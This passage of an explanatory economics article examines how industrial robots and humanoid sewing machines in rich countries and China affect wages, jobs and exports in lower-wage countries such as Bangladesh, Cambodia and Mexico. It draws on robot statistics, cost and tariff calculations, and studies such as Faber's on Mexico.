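# Robots in place of low-wage manual labour: the economic effects on exporting countries

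## How countries export cheap manual labour, and how robots enter

Many lower-wage countries earn much of their foreign currency by selling manual labour in two ways. They export goods made with it, such as shirts sewn in Dhaka for a shop in Hamburg. Their workers also take jobs abroad, such as on a building site in Qatar or a farm in California, and send part of their wages home. Economists call this money remittances. The term *exporting country* means a lower-wage country that sells abroad either goods made with much manual labour or the labour of its migrants.

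The goods that countries export using cheap manual labour are mostly ones that machines still produce badly or expensively: garments, shoes, assembled electronics, and hand-picked crops such as berries. Garments bring in more than four-fifths of Bangladesh's earnings from goods exports, and garments, shoes and travel bags bring in about half of Cambodia's. Countries also export labour through migrants, whose remittances in 2024 equalled more than two-fifths of Tajikistan's gross domestic product and about a quarter of Nepal's and Honduras's. Some countries do both. Mexico assembles cars and electronics for American buyers, sells them berries and tomatoes, and supplies much of the workforce on American farms, so machines in factories and on farms in both countries affect Mexican wages.

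Countries that export manufactured goods have more at stake than export earnings. South Korea, Taiwan and then China climbed out of poverty through factory work, and countries that started later hope to follow. Joerg Mayer, an economist at the United Nations trade body UNCTAD, reviewed this history in *Robots and Industrialization* (2018). He reported that sustained development has been associated with a manufacturing share of employment above 18 percent, and that manufacturing's share of employment predicts later prosperity better than its share of output does. This correlation does not prove that factory jobs caused the prosperity. If they did, however, robots that cut those jobs would remove a source of development even if output held up.

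### What counts as a robot

The technical meaning of "industrial robot" is narrower than the everyday one. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry association whose counts most research relies on, largely follows the international standard in defining an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with three or more axes, used in industry. Müller (2025) explains these terms in *World Robotics 2025*, the federation's statistical yearbook. "Automatically controlled" means that a program runs the machine rather than a person. "Reprogrammable" means that engineers can change its motions without altering the mechanism, and "multipurpose" means that they can adapt it to a different application, such as packing instead of welding, with some mechanical alteration. A manipulator is a set of jointed or sliding segments, in practice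 often an arm. The axes are the directions in which it moves or turns.

Most automated machines do not meet these criteria. A knitting machine cannot be set to do another kind of work. Computer-controlled machine tools have run from programs since the 1960s, but as Mayer points out, they perform very specific tasks and lack a robot's dexterity. The federation also excludes dedicated equipment, including the machines that assemble printed circuit boards. This complicates the study of exporting countries because circuit boards go into much of the electronics these countries sell, and a factory could automate heavily without adding to the robot count.

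Most farm machines don't count as robots either. A combine harvester, for example, has a driver and a single purpose. A manipulator that a person steers from a distance (teleoperation) counts as a "robotic device" and is left out of the industrial figures. IFR is only now starting to collect data on humanoids, which are general-purpose machines with a roughly human shape. IFR's *China Makes "AI-Powered Robots" Core of National Strategy* ruled out their mass adoption as factory helpers in the near and medium term.

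So a study that finds robots have little effect in a poor country doesn't show that machines in general have little effect there. Mayer similarly notes that in many developing countries, the simple mechanisation of heavy work continues to change production, in addition to any effect of robots.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Robots seldom do a whole job, so economists treat production as a list of tasks and a job as a bundle of them. Someone on an assembly line picks parts from a tray, fits them, drives screws, checks the result, clears jams and trains new hires. A robot might drive the screws and fit some of the parts. Whether the employer buys it depends on cost, because a robot that can do a task may not do it more cheaply than a person.

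Suppose that 100 workers assemble 1,000 radios a day, and that robots take over tasks which filled the time of 30 of them. At the old output the plant now needs 70 workers. This fall is the *displacement effect*. But the radios have also become cheaper to make, and if the plant lowers its price and sells more of them, it needs more people for the remaining tasks and more parts from its suppliers. That rise is the *scale effect*. To get back to 100 workers the plant would have to sell about 1,430 radios a day, or 43 percent more than before. In general, if machines take over a share *s* of the labour in each unit, employment recovers only when output has grown by

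*s* / (1 − *s*),

which comes to 11 percent when *s* is a tenth and 100 percent when it is a half.

Whether sales grow that much depends on how buyers respond to the lower price. If robots make radios 10 percent cheaper, a single plant might raise its sales by 43 percent by taking orders from its rivals. A whole industry probably could not, because so small a price cut would not lead people to buy that many more radios. This is one reason a firm that automates can add workers while employment in its industry falls.

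Earlier waves of technology created new tasks for people in the long run, and some hope this one will too. Mayer was doubtful, because the new machines probably need only a few highly skilled operators, whereas earlier ones needed many workers at every skill level.

With trade, displacement and the scale effect can occur in different countries. Suppose a German carmaker has offshored some work to Morocco, where wages are lower. If robots in Germany take over that work, they displace Moroccan workers. If the robots instead replace German workers and the carmaker grows, it may order more from its Moroccan supplier, so that Morocco receives part of the scale effect and little of the displacement. Theory alone does not show which of these effects is larger.

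### How many robots there are, and where

According to the International Federation of Robotics' latest count, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026), the world had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, 354,000 of them in China. India installed about 10,500, after growth averaging 27 percent a year since 2020. Mexico installed fewer than 5,200, in its third year of decline. The federation expects installations worldwide to reach 806,000 in 2029.

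The table lists installations and robot density, here the number of robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The densities come from the federation's November release, which the Spanish trade magazine Interempresas published as *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania* (2026).

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
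|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% | – |
| Mexico | under 5,200 | −7% | 64 |

For now, robots are concentrated in electronics, which many exporting countries assemble, and in cars, which matter to Mexico and a few others, rather than in the garments and shoes on which Bangladesh and Cambodia depend. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reported from the same data that in China, electronics firms installed 96,400 robots, carmakers and their suppliers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700. These three groups accounted for more than seven in ten of the robots installed there. Bangladesh and Cambodia have no separate entries among the 76 geographical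 units that Müller lists, so any robots there are presumably counted under "Other Asia".

Even the published number of robots in use is an estimate. Outside Japan, the federation assumes that every robot works for exactly twelve years, so it adds up the last twelve years of installations. An old pilot study suggested that the average life was closer to fifteen years, while Müller expects recent low-cost robots to last less than five. If buyers keep shifting to cheap models, the published number will come to exceed the true one.

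Robot density is even less reliable, because it divides that estimate by a count of workers. In 2024 the federation drew wide attention with a press release, IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density*. In the yearbook that followed, Müller repeated the ranking, giving China 567 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024, Germany 449 and Japan 446. Then in April 2026, IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* put China's density for the same year at 166, 22nd in the world. The world average for 2024 also dropped, from 177 to 132, because the federation had changed the number of Chinese workers it divided by.

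A blogger, ameliakmichael, had already found the fault. Dividing the stock of robots by the density gives the workforce that the federation must have used, and *China's Robot Density is Overstated* put this at about 37 million people for 2023. That was close to the 35.8 million in China's statistical yearbook, a figure that covers only "urban non-private units" and so leaves out private and rural firms. China's economic census for 2023 found 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed manufacturing workers.

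The same arithmetic on the 2024 figures all but proves the diagnosis. China then had 43.5 percent of the 4,663,773 robots in Müller, or about 2.03 million, and a density of 567 implies 35.8 million workers, the yearbook's number again. The revised 166 implies about 122 million, which suggests that the federation now counts the self-employed as well. (The blogger's own estimate was 167, but for 2023 and without the self-employed, so the near-perfect match with the revision is partly luck.)

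The gap between 567 and 166 matters to exporting countries. At 567, China is among the most automated economies in the world, while at 166 it still employs more than 100 million people in manufacturing and has a great deal left to automate. The newest figures are also not safe to compare with older ones. South Korea's density fell from 1,220 for 2024 to 1,066 for 2025, although its factories installed 30,000 robots in between, most likely because of another change in the employment count.

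### Two towns and two industries

Countries that install many robots differ from others in too many ways for a comparison between countries to isolate how robots affect workers, so researchers often compare local labour markets within one country. A local labour market is an area within which people both live and work, such as a commuting zone or a district. The number of robots in each area is usually unknown, so researchers estimate it with a measure called *shift-share exposure*, which weights the growth of robots in each industry by the area's initial employment in that industry.

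Imagine a country with two towns of equal size, Alder and Birch, and two industries. At the start, 80 percent of Alder's workers are in electronics and 20 percent in garments. In Birch the shares are the other way round. Over the next ten years electronics firms across the country add 10 robots per 1,000 workers, and garment firms add 1. The exposures are

Alder: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2

Birch: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8

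robots per 1,000 workers. Now suppose that the share of adults with a job falls by 3.0 percentage points in Alder and by 0.3 in Birch. Alder has lost 2.7 points more, with 5.4 more robots per 1,000 workers, so each extra robot per 1,000 workers goes with a loss of half a point. Real studies do this with hundreds of areas and adjust for other differences between them, but the logic is the same. The initial shares matter because later ones may already reflect the robots.

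The half point is only a correlation. A boom in electronics may have made firms hire people and buy robots at the same time, which would hide some of the damage. Or the industry may have already been in trouble and bought robots to survive, which would exaggerate it. Researchers therefore look for an *instrument*, something that changes robot adoption but affects jobs only through that adoption. A common choice is the growth of robots in the same industries in other countries. The reasoning is that better and cheaper robots drive adoption everywhere, while a boom peculiar to one country does not. If electronics firms abroad added 12 robots per 1,000 workers and garment firms added 1, Alder's exposure by the foreign figures is 9.8 and Birch's is 3.2. Researchers use these numbers to predict exposure at home, then relate jobs to the predicted exposure alone.

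This reasoning can fail in an exporting country, because robots abroad may affect Alder's jobs directly by taking its orders, not only through the robots in Alder. A worldwide slump in electronics would also make the instrument invalid. For some questions, researchers instead study the foreign robots themselves, weighting robot growth in the customers' industries by what each town used to make or sell.

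Even with a good instrument, a comparison between towns cannot give a national total. Suppose that robots also make the whole country richer, and that this adds 2 percentage points to employment in both towns. Alder's change is now −1.0 and Birch's is +1.7. The gap is still 2.7 points, and the estimate is still half a point per robot, but the average change in employment across the two towns has gone from −1.65 points to +0.35. The comparison gives the same result in both cases because any effect shared equally by the towns cancels out. Birch also becomes a less reliable comparison if people who lose their jobs in Alder look for work there and push wages down, because Alder's robots are then affecting Birch too.

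### The channels

Robots and farm machines reach workers in exporting countries by six channels:

- A customer's factory installs robots and makes at home what it used to buy abroad. This is reshoring, a word that many studies stretch to cover production that never leaves.
- A customer's factory installs robots, grows, and orders more parts and materials from abroad.
- A factory in the exporting country installs robots of its own, needs fewer hands for each unit, and may win more orders.
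- A competitor in another country, above all China, automates and undersells the exporting country in the markets they share.
- Farms in the exporting country buy machines to harvest or process the crops that they sell abroad.
- Farms in a richer country buy machines for work that migrants did, and the migrants' families receive less money.

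## When a robot costs less than a low-wage worker

All six channels depend on whether a machine does a task for less than a person would. A robot earns no wage, so the comparison needs a figure for what it costs to get an hour's worth of a worker's output from it:

robot cost per worker-equivalent hour = (annualised purchase and integration + maintenance + energy and supervision) / (hours run per year × speed relative to a worker)

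Integration is the work of making a robot useful on a particular line: grippers, guards, programming, testing. To annualise the price is to turn it into equal yearly payments. A robot that costs *P*, lasts *n* years and ties up money at an interest rate *r* costs

*P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

a year. The denominator of the rule turns the robot's hours into a worker's, so that 20 hours at half a worker's speed count as ten.

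Suppose a robot costs $60,000 installed and lasts five years, with interest at 8 percent. The yearly payment is about $15,000, and maintenance, energy and supervision add $6,000. If the robot runs for 6,000 hours a year at 60 percent of a worker's speed, it does 3,600 worker-hours of work at about $5.84 each. That is far less than an American sewing worker costs an hour and far more than a Bangladeshi one does.

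### A six-dollar shirt

Suppose an American retailer pays $6 for an imported shirt that takes 20 minutes of labour at $1 an hour. A robot at home would do the same 20 minutes of work at $5.84 an hour, so using workers abroad saves (5.84 − 1.00) × 20/60, or about $1.61. Importing the shirt adds a 16 percent tariff, which is $0.96, and $0.30 of freight. The total of $1.26 is less than the saving, so the work stays abroad. If the government adds 20 percentage points to the tariff, the cost of importing rises to $2.46, which is more than the saving, and the work returns to the United States.

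In general, it returns when

(*R* − *w*) × *h* < *t* × *p* + *f*

where *R* is the robot's hourly cost, *w* the foreign wage, *h* the hours of labour in each shirt, *t* the tariff rate, *p* the import price and *f* the freight. With the numbers above, the tariff that tips the balance is about 22 percent. The rule assumes that cloth, rent and everything else cost the same in both places, which flatters the home factory, since most cloth comes from Asia.

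A shirt factory in Dhaka pays no tariff to use its own workers, so the same robot would save it money only if the robot's cost, *R*, fell below the cost of labour, *w*, here $1. The factory can therefore lose orders to robots abroad long before robots of its own are worth buying.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Robot cost per worker-equivalent hour | Tariff above which the work returns |
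|---|---|---|
| None | $5.84 | 22% |
| Robot works at 40% of a worker's speed | $8.76 | 38% |
| Robot works at a worker's full speed | $3.50 | 9% |
| Robot runs 2,500 hours a year | $14.02 | 67% |
| Robot lasts three years | $8.13 | 35% |
| Robot costs $44,000 installed | $4.73 | 16% |
| Foreign wage is $0.65 an hour | $5.84 | 24% |

The foreign wage has little effect because it is already a small part of the total, but hours and speed matter a great deal. If a factory runs one eight-hour shift six days a week, its machines work about 2,500 hours a year, and the robot costs more than twice as much per hour of work.

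### The inputs in late 2026

A dollar an hour is somewhat above the legal minimum in Bangladesh. In November, after weeks of violent protests, a government wage board raised the minimum for entry-level garment workers by 36 percent to 17,000 taka, or $136, a month, according to ABC News' *Bangladesh raises minimum wage for garment workers after weeks of protests* (2026). At 48 hours a week, or 208 hours a month, that is $0.65 an hour. Experienced workers earn more, and overtime and bonuses add to labour costs. The rise adds less than six cents to the labour cost of the shirt, so it does little to make the robot cheaper than a worker.

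The most relevant robot price is that of Aini, a humanoid sewing robot that the Chinese company Aitu launched on 28 October. Aitu belongs to Jack Technology, the world's largest seller of industrial sewing machines. *被“00后”抛弃的流水线，正在押注机器人* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Aini costs 308,000 yuan, about $44,000. Deployment, maintenance and software cost extra, so $60,000 installed is a fair guess. Other humanoids fit for industrial work usually sell for 500,000 to 600,000 yuan or more.

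The same article describes a shirt line at the manufacturer Sunrise that needed 40 workers before Aitu's equipment arrived and makes 1,000 plain shirts a day. If those 40 people worked eight hours, each shirt took 19 minutes of their time, close to the 20 in the example. The automated line runs 20 hours a day, or 6,000 hours over 300 days. But it is a demonstration line with a steady product, and few garment factories run that long.

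The ordinary American duty on a cotton T-shirt is 16.5 percent. In July the United States added 10 percent on goods from Bangladesh and 17 other countries, saying they had not done enough to keep out raw materials made with forced labour, according to The Daily Star's *US again imposes 10% tariff on Bangladesh* (2026). On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed new rates for 14 economies. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists 18 percent for Bangladesh, Cambodia and Indonesia, and 35 percent for Vietnam, falling to 20 if Vietnam concludes a trade agreement. The proposed rates take account of some existing duties, so importers would not simply add them to July's. Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reports that none can take effect before a hearing on 25 January.

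The United States therefore already charges a tariff of about 26 percent on a Bangladeshi T-shirt, and would charge about 34 percent under the proposal. Both rates are above the 22 percent at which production of the shirt in the example would move back to the United States. But American retailers still import almost all their shirts, mainly because no robot on sale can do all 20 minutes of the work.

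### Why cloth is hard

Industrial sewing machines have long stitched faster and more evenly than people can by hand, but workers still lift one piece of cloth off a stack, smooth it, turn it, line it up with another piece and feed both to the needle.

Rigid parts make such work easy for a machine. Once a robot grips a car door, the position of the grip determines the position of every other point on the door. A sleeve folds, stretches and slips, so the robot's cameras have to find its shape again after each movement. The top piece on a stack also clings to the one below, and the right force for gripping denim is wrong for silk. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, compared handling fabric to picking up tofu, because too much force deforms it and too little fails to hold it.

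A car plant may make one model for years, while a garment factory may switch from shirts to trousers within weeks. If engineers have to retrain and adjust the robots at each switch, the line stands idle and the robots work fewer hours, which raises their cost per hour.

Inventors have tried several ways to get robots to sew soft cloth. In 2016 the American company Sewbo stiffened cloth with a water-soluble chemical, had an ordinary industrial robot sew it into a T-shirt, and then rinsed the chemical out. This works, but it adds a wetting and a drying step to every garment and suits only cloth that can withstand the treatment. SoftWear Automation, of Atlanta, left the cloth soft and used fast cameras to track its threads while the worktable moved it under the needle. In 2017 a Chinese manufacturer planned to use these machines to make T-shirts in Arkansas at a labour cost of 33 cents each,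 but T-shirt making did not return to the United States on any scale.

### The Speedfactories

Adidas tried to sew as little as possible. Its first Speedfactory, in Ansbach, Bavaria, began making running shoes in 2016, and a second near Atlanta followed. Machines knitted the shoe's upper part in one piece and fused other parts to it, which removed many of the cutting and stitching steps that employ people in Vietnam and Indonesia. Adidas wanted to make shoes near its customers and within days of an order, and commentators took the plants as a sign that shoemaking would leave Asia.

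Adidas's two automated shoe plants had about 160 employees each, and the company hoped each would make around half a million pairs a year. Adidas was then selling about 400 million pairs a year, so even at full output the two plants would have made only about one pair in 400. In November 2019 the company announced that it would close both by April 2020 and use some of their technology at suppliers in Asia.

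Adidas never published the cost per pair, so outsiders cannot apply the cost rule to the Speedfactories. But the plants could make only a narrow range of shoes, mostly running shoes with knitted uppers, and not the leather models with rubber soles that make up much of the company's sales. Equipment that suits only a few models stands idle when those models sell badly. The Asian suppliers already had the materials, component makers and volume, and could add the useful machines to their existing operations. The closures are good evidence against one design of factory, but weaker evidence about robots that can switch between products.

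### Sewing robots on trial in China

Aitu designs its robots to do the worker's job at the worker's own table. The company recorded about 100,000 hours of sewing in real factories to train a model that combines sight and touch, so that the robot can adjust its grip to the fabric. The robot looks vaguely like a woman, but it has a wheeled base instead of legs and two- or three-fingered grippers instead of hands. Aitu considered hands, but a pair it bought from a leading maker to play rock-paper-scissors with visitors at a trade fair wore out within a day, Lou told 王 and 陆 (2026), in *机器人会“踩”缝纫机了 一台顶两三个人*. Hands and legs would also have at least doubled the cost.

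In the trials that Xinhua described in July, the robots separated plies of fabric correctly 97 percent of the time, for one product category and one type of fabric, and more than 98 percent of the resulting sewing met quality standards, according to the company's own figures. If a shirt needs 20 such separations, a 97 percent success rate means that only 54 percent of shirts get through without a failure. Many failures delay the work by only a few seconds, because the robot can try again, but others need a person.

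The robots' speed has improved quickly. Lou put it at 18 to 19 percent of a worker's in 2025 and at 35 to 40 percent in August 2026. By November, Aitu's chief executive, Zhang Hanwen, put it at 50 to 70 percent. On five shirt operations at the manufacturer Chenfeng, including collars, cuffs and buttonholes, the robots' speed ranged from 40 to 96 percent of a worker's.

*时装厂来了机器人裁缝* (叶, 2026) describes a visit to the fashion company Peacebird in Ningbo, where a robot was feeding cuff pieces to an automatic sewing machine. Guided by red dots on the cloth, the robot lifted a piece, turned, set it down slightly off target and nudged it to the left. It then lost more time waiting for the machine to finish before fetching the next piece. Zhang expects to save time by having the robot place one piece while the machine sews another. Peacebird uses the robots only for its simplest class of operations,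 but the company estimates that this class makes up more than 70 percent of garment work. Fitting zips belongs to the hardest 10 percent.

Aitu's estimates of the payback period, the time in which savings cover the purchase price, range from 18 months to two years. 易 calculated that a two-year payback requires net savings of about 12,800 yuan a month. Migrant workers in Chinese manufacturing earned an average of 5,126 yuan a month in 2025. A robot that runs around the clock at 60 percent of a worker's speed replaces 1.8 people on eight-hour shifts, which saves about 9,200 yuan a month in wages and pays off the robot in just under three years. For a two-year payback, insurance, recruitment and other employment costs must add about 40 percent to wages, and the robot's upkeep must cost nothing. At 40 percent of a worker's speed, the top speed in August, payback takes more than four years. The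 18-month estimate is therefore achievable only if workers are expensive or the robots perform better than they had when the company first gave it.

Chinese factories may buy robots anyway, because many cannot find workers at the going wage. Garment firms there are short of 20 to 30 percent of the workers they need, according to the industry's federation. The share of migrant workers who are in their twenties fell from 21.1 percent in 2020 to 15.8 percent in 2025. Without a robot, a factory that cannot fill a job has to lose orders or offer a higher wage, and either costs more than the average wage.

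Aini's price equals about five years of a Chinese migrant worker's wages but 27 years of the new Bangladeshi minimum wage. Even if one robot replaced three workers in Bangladesh, it would take nine years to pay for itself. Vietnam and Thailand pay more than Bangladesh, and Aitu has begun to export to both, as well as to Uzbekistan (朱, 贺 and 许, 2026, *巧手机器人齐上阵 智能缝制提质增效*). A dedicated factory for the robots opened in Taizhou on 25 November and will be able to build 10,000 a year once it has a second production line.

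The Sunrise line is the best guide to what such robots can do for a whole garment. It now needs 12 workers instead of 40, a cut of 70 percent. Seven robots working at 60 percent of a person's speed for 20 hours a day do the work of only about ten people on eight-hour shifts, so automatic cutting and conveying probably account for most of the 28 jobs cut.

If that line moved to the United States, machines would do 14 of the 20 minutes of labour in the shirt example and people the other 6. With machines at $5.84 an hour and people at $20, the work would cost $3.36 a shirt, against $0.33 abroad. The break-even tariff, above which the sewing would come home, therefore rises from 22 to 46 percent. Bangladesh's tariff would stay well below that even if the November proposal took effect. Vietnam's would be above it, at 51 percent, without a trade agreement, but a retailer could then buy from Bangladesh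 instead of bringing the sewing home. The work stays abroad in this version mostly because of the six minutes that machines cannot do. Each further minute they take over saves $0.24 a shirt and lowers the break-even tariff by four points.

### Humanoids

Investors hope that general-purpose humanoids will do what specialised machines cannot. In its first count, the International Federation of Robotics put worldwide sales for industrial and professional service use at about 7,000 in 2025, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). That is roughly one for every 85 ordinary industrial robots that factories installed. The federation counts a robot as humanoid if it looks human-like and can operate autonomously in places designed for people. This definition does not require legs, so a machine like Aitu's could qualify. The federation's secretary general,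 Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of the 7,000 went to research institutions or to companies that use them to collect training data. Carmakers, the main early users, had only a handful or a few dozen in each plant.

Sales in 2026 are much higher. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reported in December that Counterpoint Research put shipments at more than 16,000 in the third quarter and 38,000 over the first three quarters. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth. Bank of America had forecast 90,000 shipments for 2026 and 1.2 million for 2030. Reaching the 2026 figure would take about 52,000 in the last quarter.

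The American market is further behind. Agility Robotics, which in November became the first specialist humanoid maker to list its shares in the United States, sold no robots in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). A related company has ordered 1,000 of its robots for $300 million, to ship from 2027. At $300,000 per robot, and with the shirt example's other assumptions unchanged, an hour of a worker's output would cost about $22.50, more than a sewing worker costs in the United States. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids from the Texan firm Apptronik into its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

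Some of these robots are already faster than people at narrow tasks. Xinhua reported that a robot called the G2 tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. The robot stayed at one station, and the aluminium parts were all the same shape.

Teaching a robot a new task is slower. At a state-funded training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, trainers wearing headsets guide humanoids through jobs such as sorting crates and packing noodles. An experienced trainer gets one usable movement in 50 attempts and a novice one in 300, according to Reuters' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026). Newer software may make training much faster. The American startup Generalist reports that its GEN-1.5 model completed about 60 percent of simple tasks after a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, according to Reuters' *China's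 robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026). That success rate is too low for a factory, but a robot that learned a new shirt in seconds and sewed it reliably would remove the stoppages that make fashion so expensive to automate. Investors are funding efforts to make such progress. Chinese companies that work on AI for robots raised 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier.

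### Earlier forecasts of jobs at risk

Warnings that robots would soon replace Asia's garment workers are at least ten years old. In 2016 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, published *ASEAN in Transformation*, by Jae-Hee Chang, Gary Rynhart and Phu Huynh. The report estimated that 64 percent of wage workers in textiles, clothing and footwear in Indonesia were at high risk of automation, as were 86 percent in Vietnam and 88 percent in Cambodia. It used a method that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had devised for American occupations. The method scored how likely each occupation was to become automatable over a decade or two and classed scores above 70 percent as high risk.

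Over the first of those decades, employment in Cambodia's garment, shoe and travel-goods factories grew from between 600,000 and 750,000 people in 2016, depending on which factories one counts, to more than 900,000 in 2025. Automation may still have limited job growth, since American tariffs on China sent orders to Cambodia and might have created even more jobs there without it. The ILO estimated what work machines might become able to do, but not whether anyone would find the machines worth paying for. Its figures were therefore not a forecast of job losses, though many readers took them as one.

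*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge whether existing technology could credibly take over a meaningful part of each of 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies. In low-income countries, 43 percent of task-and-country pairs counted as exposed to automation under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 7 percent in high-income countries. A language model's judgements are weak evidence by themselves, but in 11 of 12 countries the country-specific scores predicted the technology firms used better than fixed industry scores did. The scores cover only automation within each country, however, and a Cambodian seamstress whose own factory has no reason to automate can still lose her job to an automated factory in China.

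In *Digitalisation and the Future of Manufacturing in Africa* (2018), published by the Overseas Development Institute, a London think tank, Karishma Banga and Dirk Willem te Velde calculated when robots in American furniture factories would become cheaper than African workers. They put the date at 2034 for formal workers in Kenya and between 2038 and 2042 for Ethiopia. These dates are still ahead, so the forecast cannot yet be checked against employment in African furniture making.

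Dates of this kind are very sensitive to the growth rates behind them. If robot costs fall by a fraction *d* each year and wages rise by a fraction *g*, the two meet after

ln(*R*/*w*) / ln((1 + *g*) / (1 − *d*))

years. Take the robot at $5.84 and the worker at $1. If robot costs fall by 5 percent a year and wages rise by 5 percent, the robot becomes the cheaper of the two in about 18 years. A 10 percent annual fall in robot costs brings that down to 11 years, while a 2 percent fall with 3 percent wage growth pushes it out to 35. Nobody knows these rates well enough to choose between 11 years and 35. The crossing date is also the wrong one for an exporter to watch if its customers charge tariffs, because their robots can win back the work while they still cost several times its wage.

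## How robots in rich countries take work from exporters

A company that sells in the United States might cut metal there and have workers in Mexico fit the wires. As robots get cheaper or more capable, they cost less than the Mexican workers for more tasks, so the company has less of its work done abroad.

At first the exporter loses only the tasks that robots do more cheaply. But a plant's costs for rent, managers and machinery stay much the same when orders fall. Suppose a Mexican plant sells 400,000 wiring harnesses a year and earns $10 on each before these fixed costs, which total $3 million. Its yearly profit is $1 million. If robots in the United States take 30 percent of the orders, the plant earns only $2.8 million before fixed costs and loses $200,000. The owner may then close it, and the town also loses the other 70 percent of the work, which robots don't do more cheaply. The prospect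 of such a loss can also stop a company from building a new plant.

*Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) explains why a US company would often install robots at home rather than in Mexico. A robot costs about the same in both countries, so the company saves on freight by installing it near its US customers. Integrating it into production adds another 40 to 150 percent to the purchase price, and the specialists who do this work are easier to find in the United States.

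Individual cases rarely show whether robots were the reason a company moved production. *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* (2021), a study of Colombia, gives the example of Group Phoenix, a packaging company that in 2016 invested $48.7 million in a plant in Virginia and moved 145 jobs there from Colombia. Plastics firms are among the heaviest users of robots in the United States, but Virginia's governor attributed the move to a new manufacturing hub nearby. Faber's example was the Adidas Speedfactories, but Adidas had announced their closure nine months before the paper's date. Employment and trade statistics, especially from Mexico, provide better evidence.

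### Mexico's export towns

Since 1965 Mexico has let *maquiladoras*, plants that assemble goods for export, import their parts free of tariffs. Faber used the location of these plants in 1990, before robots were common, to work out which parts of Mexico American robots would threaten most. He divided the country into 1,805 commuting zones. For each zone,

exposure = Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ × *M*ᵢ × Δ*R*ᵢ) / *L*

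where Σᵢ means adding up over industries, *s*ᵢ is the zone's share of all Mexican maquiladora workers in industry *i* in 1990, *M*ᵢ is American imports from Mexico in that industry divided by the industry's American output in 1992, Δ*R*ᵢ is the number of robots that American firms in the industry added, and *L* is the zone's total employment in thousands.

Suppose American electronics firms add 20,000 robots, and imports from Mexico equal 5 percent of American electronics output. The formula counts 1,000 of the robots as competing with Mexican workers. It assigns 100 of those to a zone with a tenth of Mexico's maquiladora jobs in electronics. If 50,000 people work in the zone, its exposure is 2 robots per 1,000 workers. This is a form of shift-share exposure that counts foreign robots and gives weight only to export jobs.

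American firms may have bought robots because of conditions in Mexico, such as a shortage of workers in the towns that supplied those firms. Faber therefore built an instrument for the actual exposure. He replaced the American robots with robots that the same industries added in nine European countries, which trade little with Mexico, and replaced *M*ᵢ with a measure of each American industry's imports of inputs from all countries.

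Faber measured the effect on the share of working-age people who were private-sector employees, so a dismissed machinist who now sells food on the street counts as a job lost. Faber controlled for regional differences in age, schooling and industries, as well as for tariff cuts under the North American Free Trade Agreement, Chinese competition and the spread of computers.

In Mexico, one more foreign robot per 1,000 workers lowered the growth of the employment share by 0.58 percentage points per decade. Exposure rose by an average of 0.30 robots per 1,000 workers per decade, which implies a loss of 0.17 points per decade and 0.43 points between 1990 and 2015. With 62 million people of working age, that is about 270,000 jobs, or slightly more than one for each robot installed in the United States. Mexico's employment share still rose by 6.5 points over the period, and Faber estimates that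 it would have risen by about 7 without the robots.

The whole effect comes from the years after 2000. Faber found no effect in the 1990s, which makes sense because there were few robots then. But the estimate for that decade, with a standard error of 1.48, is too imprecise to detect an effect as large as the later one. A better check is that employment in the exposed zones was not already falling behind between 1970 and 1990.

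Machine operators bore nearly all of the loss, and people with only primary schooling lost the most. Faber's figures imply about 470,000 fewer machine operators, partly offset by more work in crafts, shops, labouring and other services. We would expect this pattern if robots took over assembly.

The national total is less certain than the local effect. Each extra robot per 1,000 workers reduced the number of jobs in a zone by 4.6 percent, but also its working-age population by 3.4 percent, because people left or did not move in. If those people found work elsewhere in Mexico, the estimate of 270,000 lost jobs is too high. The estimate also leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods created throughout the country.

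Faber also checked whether robots reduced exports in the same places. Between 2004 and 2014, exports grew by about $8,200 per worker, and robots reduced that growth by about $1,600 in a zone with average exposure. He treated this as a cut of roughly 20 percent and applied it to the 2 million people in export plants, which gave 400,000 fewer workers, close to his direct estimates. But the 20 percent is a share of export growth, not of total exports, so the lost exports represent fewer than 400,000 workers. The export estimate also disappears when zones are weighted equally instead of by size, and it loses statistical significance when the comparison is limited to the 251 zones that had maquiladoras in 1990. The employment estimate holds under both changes.

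### Fewer exports but no fewer jobs

The World Bank economists Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler studied the same two countries in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (2019) and reached a different conclusion about jobs. They used tax records of what each Mexican municipality exported to the United States between 2004 and 2014, and grouped the municipalities into 1,534 local labour markets. One more American robot per 1,000 workers cut growth in exports per worker by 6.7 percent. The actual increase was about half a robot per 1,000 workers, which cut growth by about 3.3 percent. Exports per worker still more than doubled in the average area over the decade.

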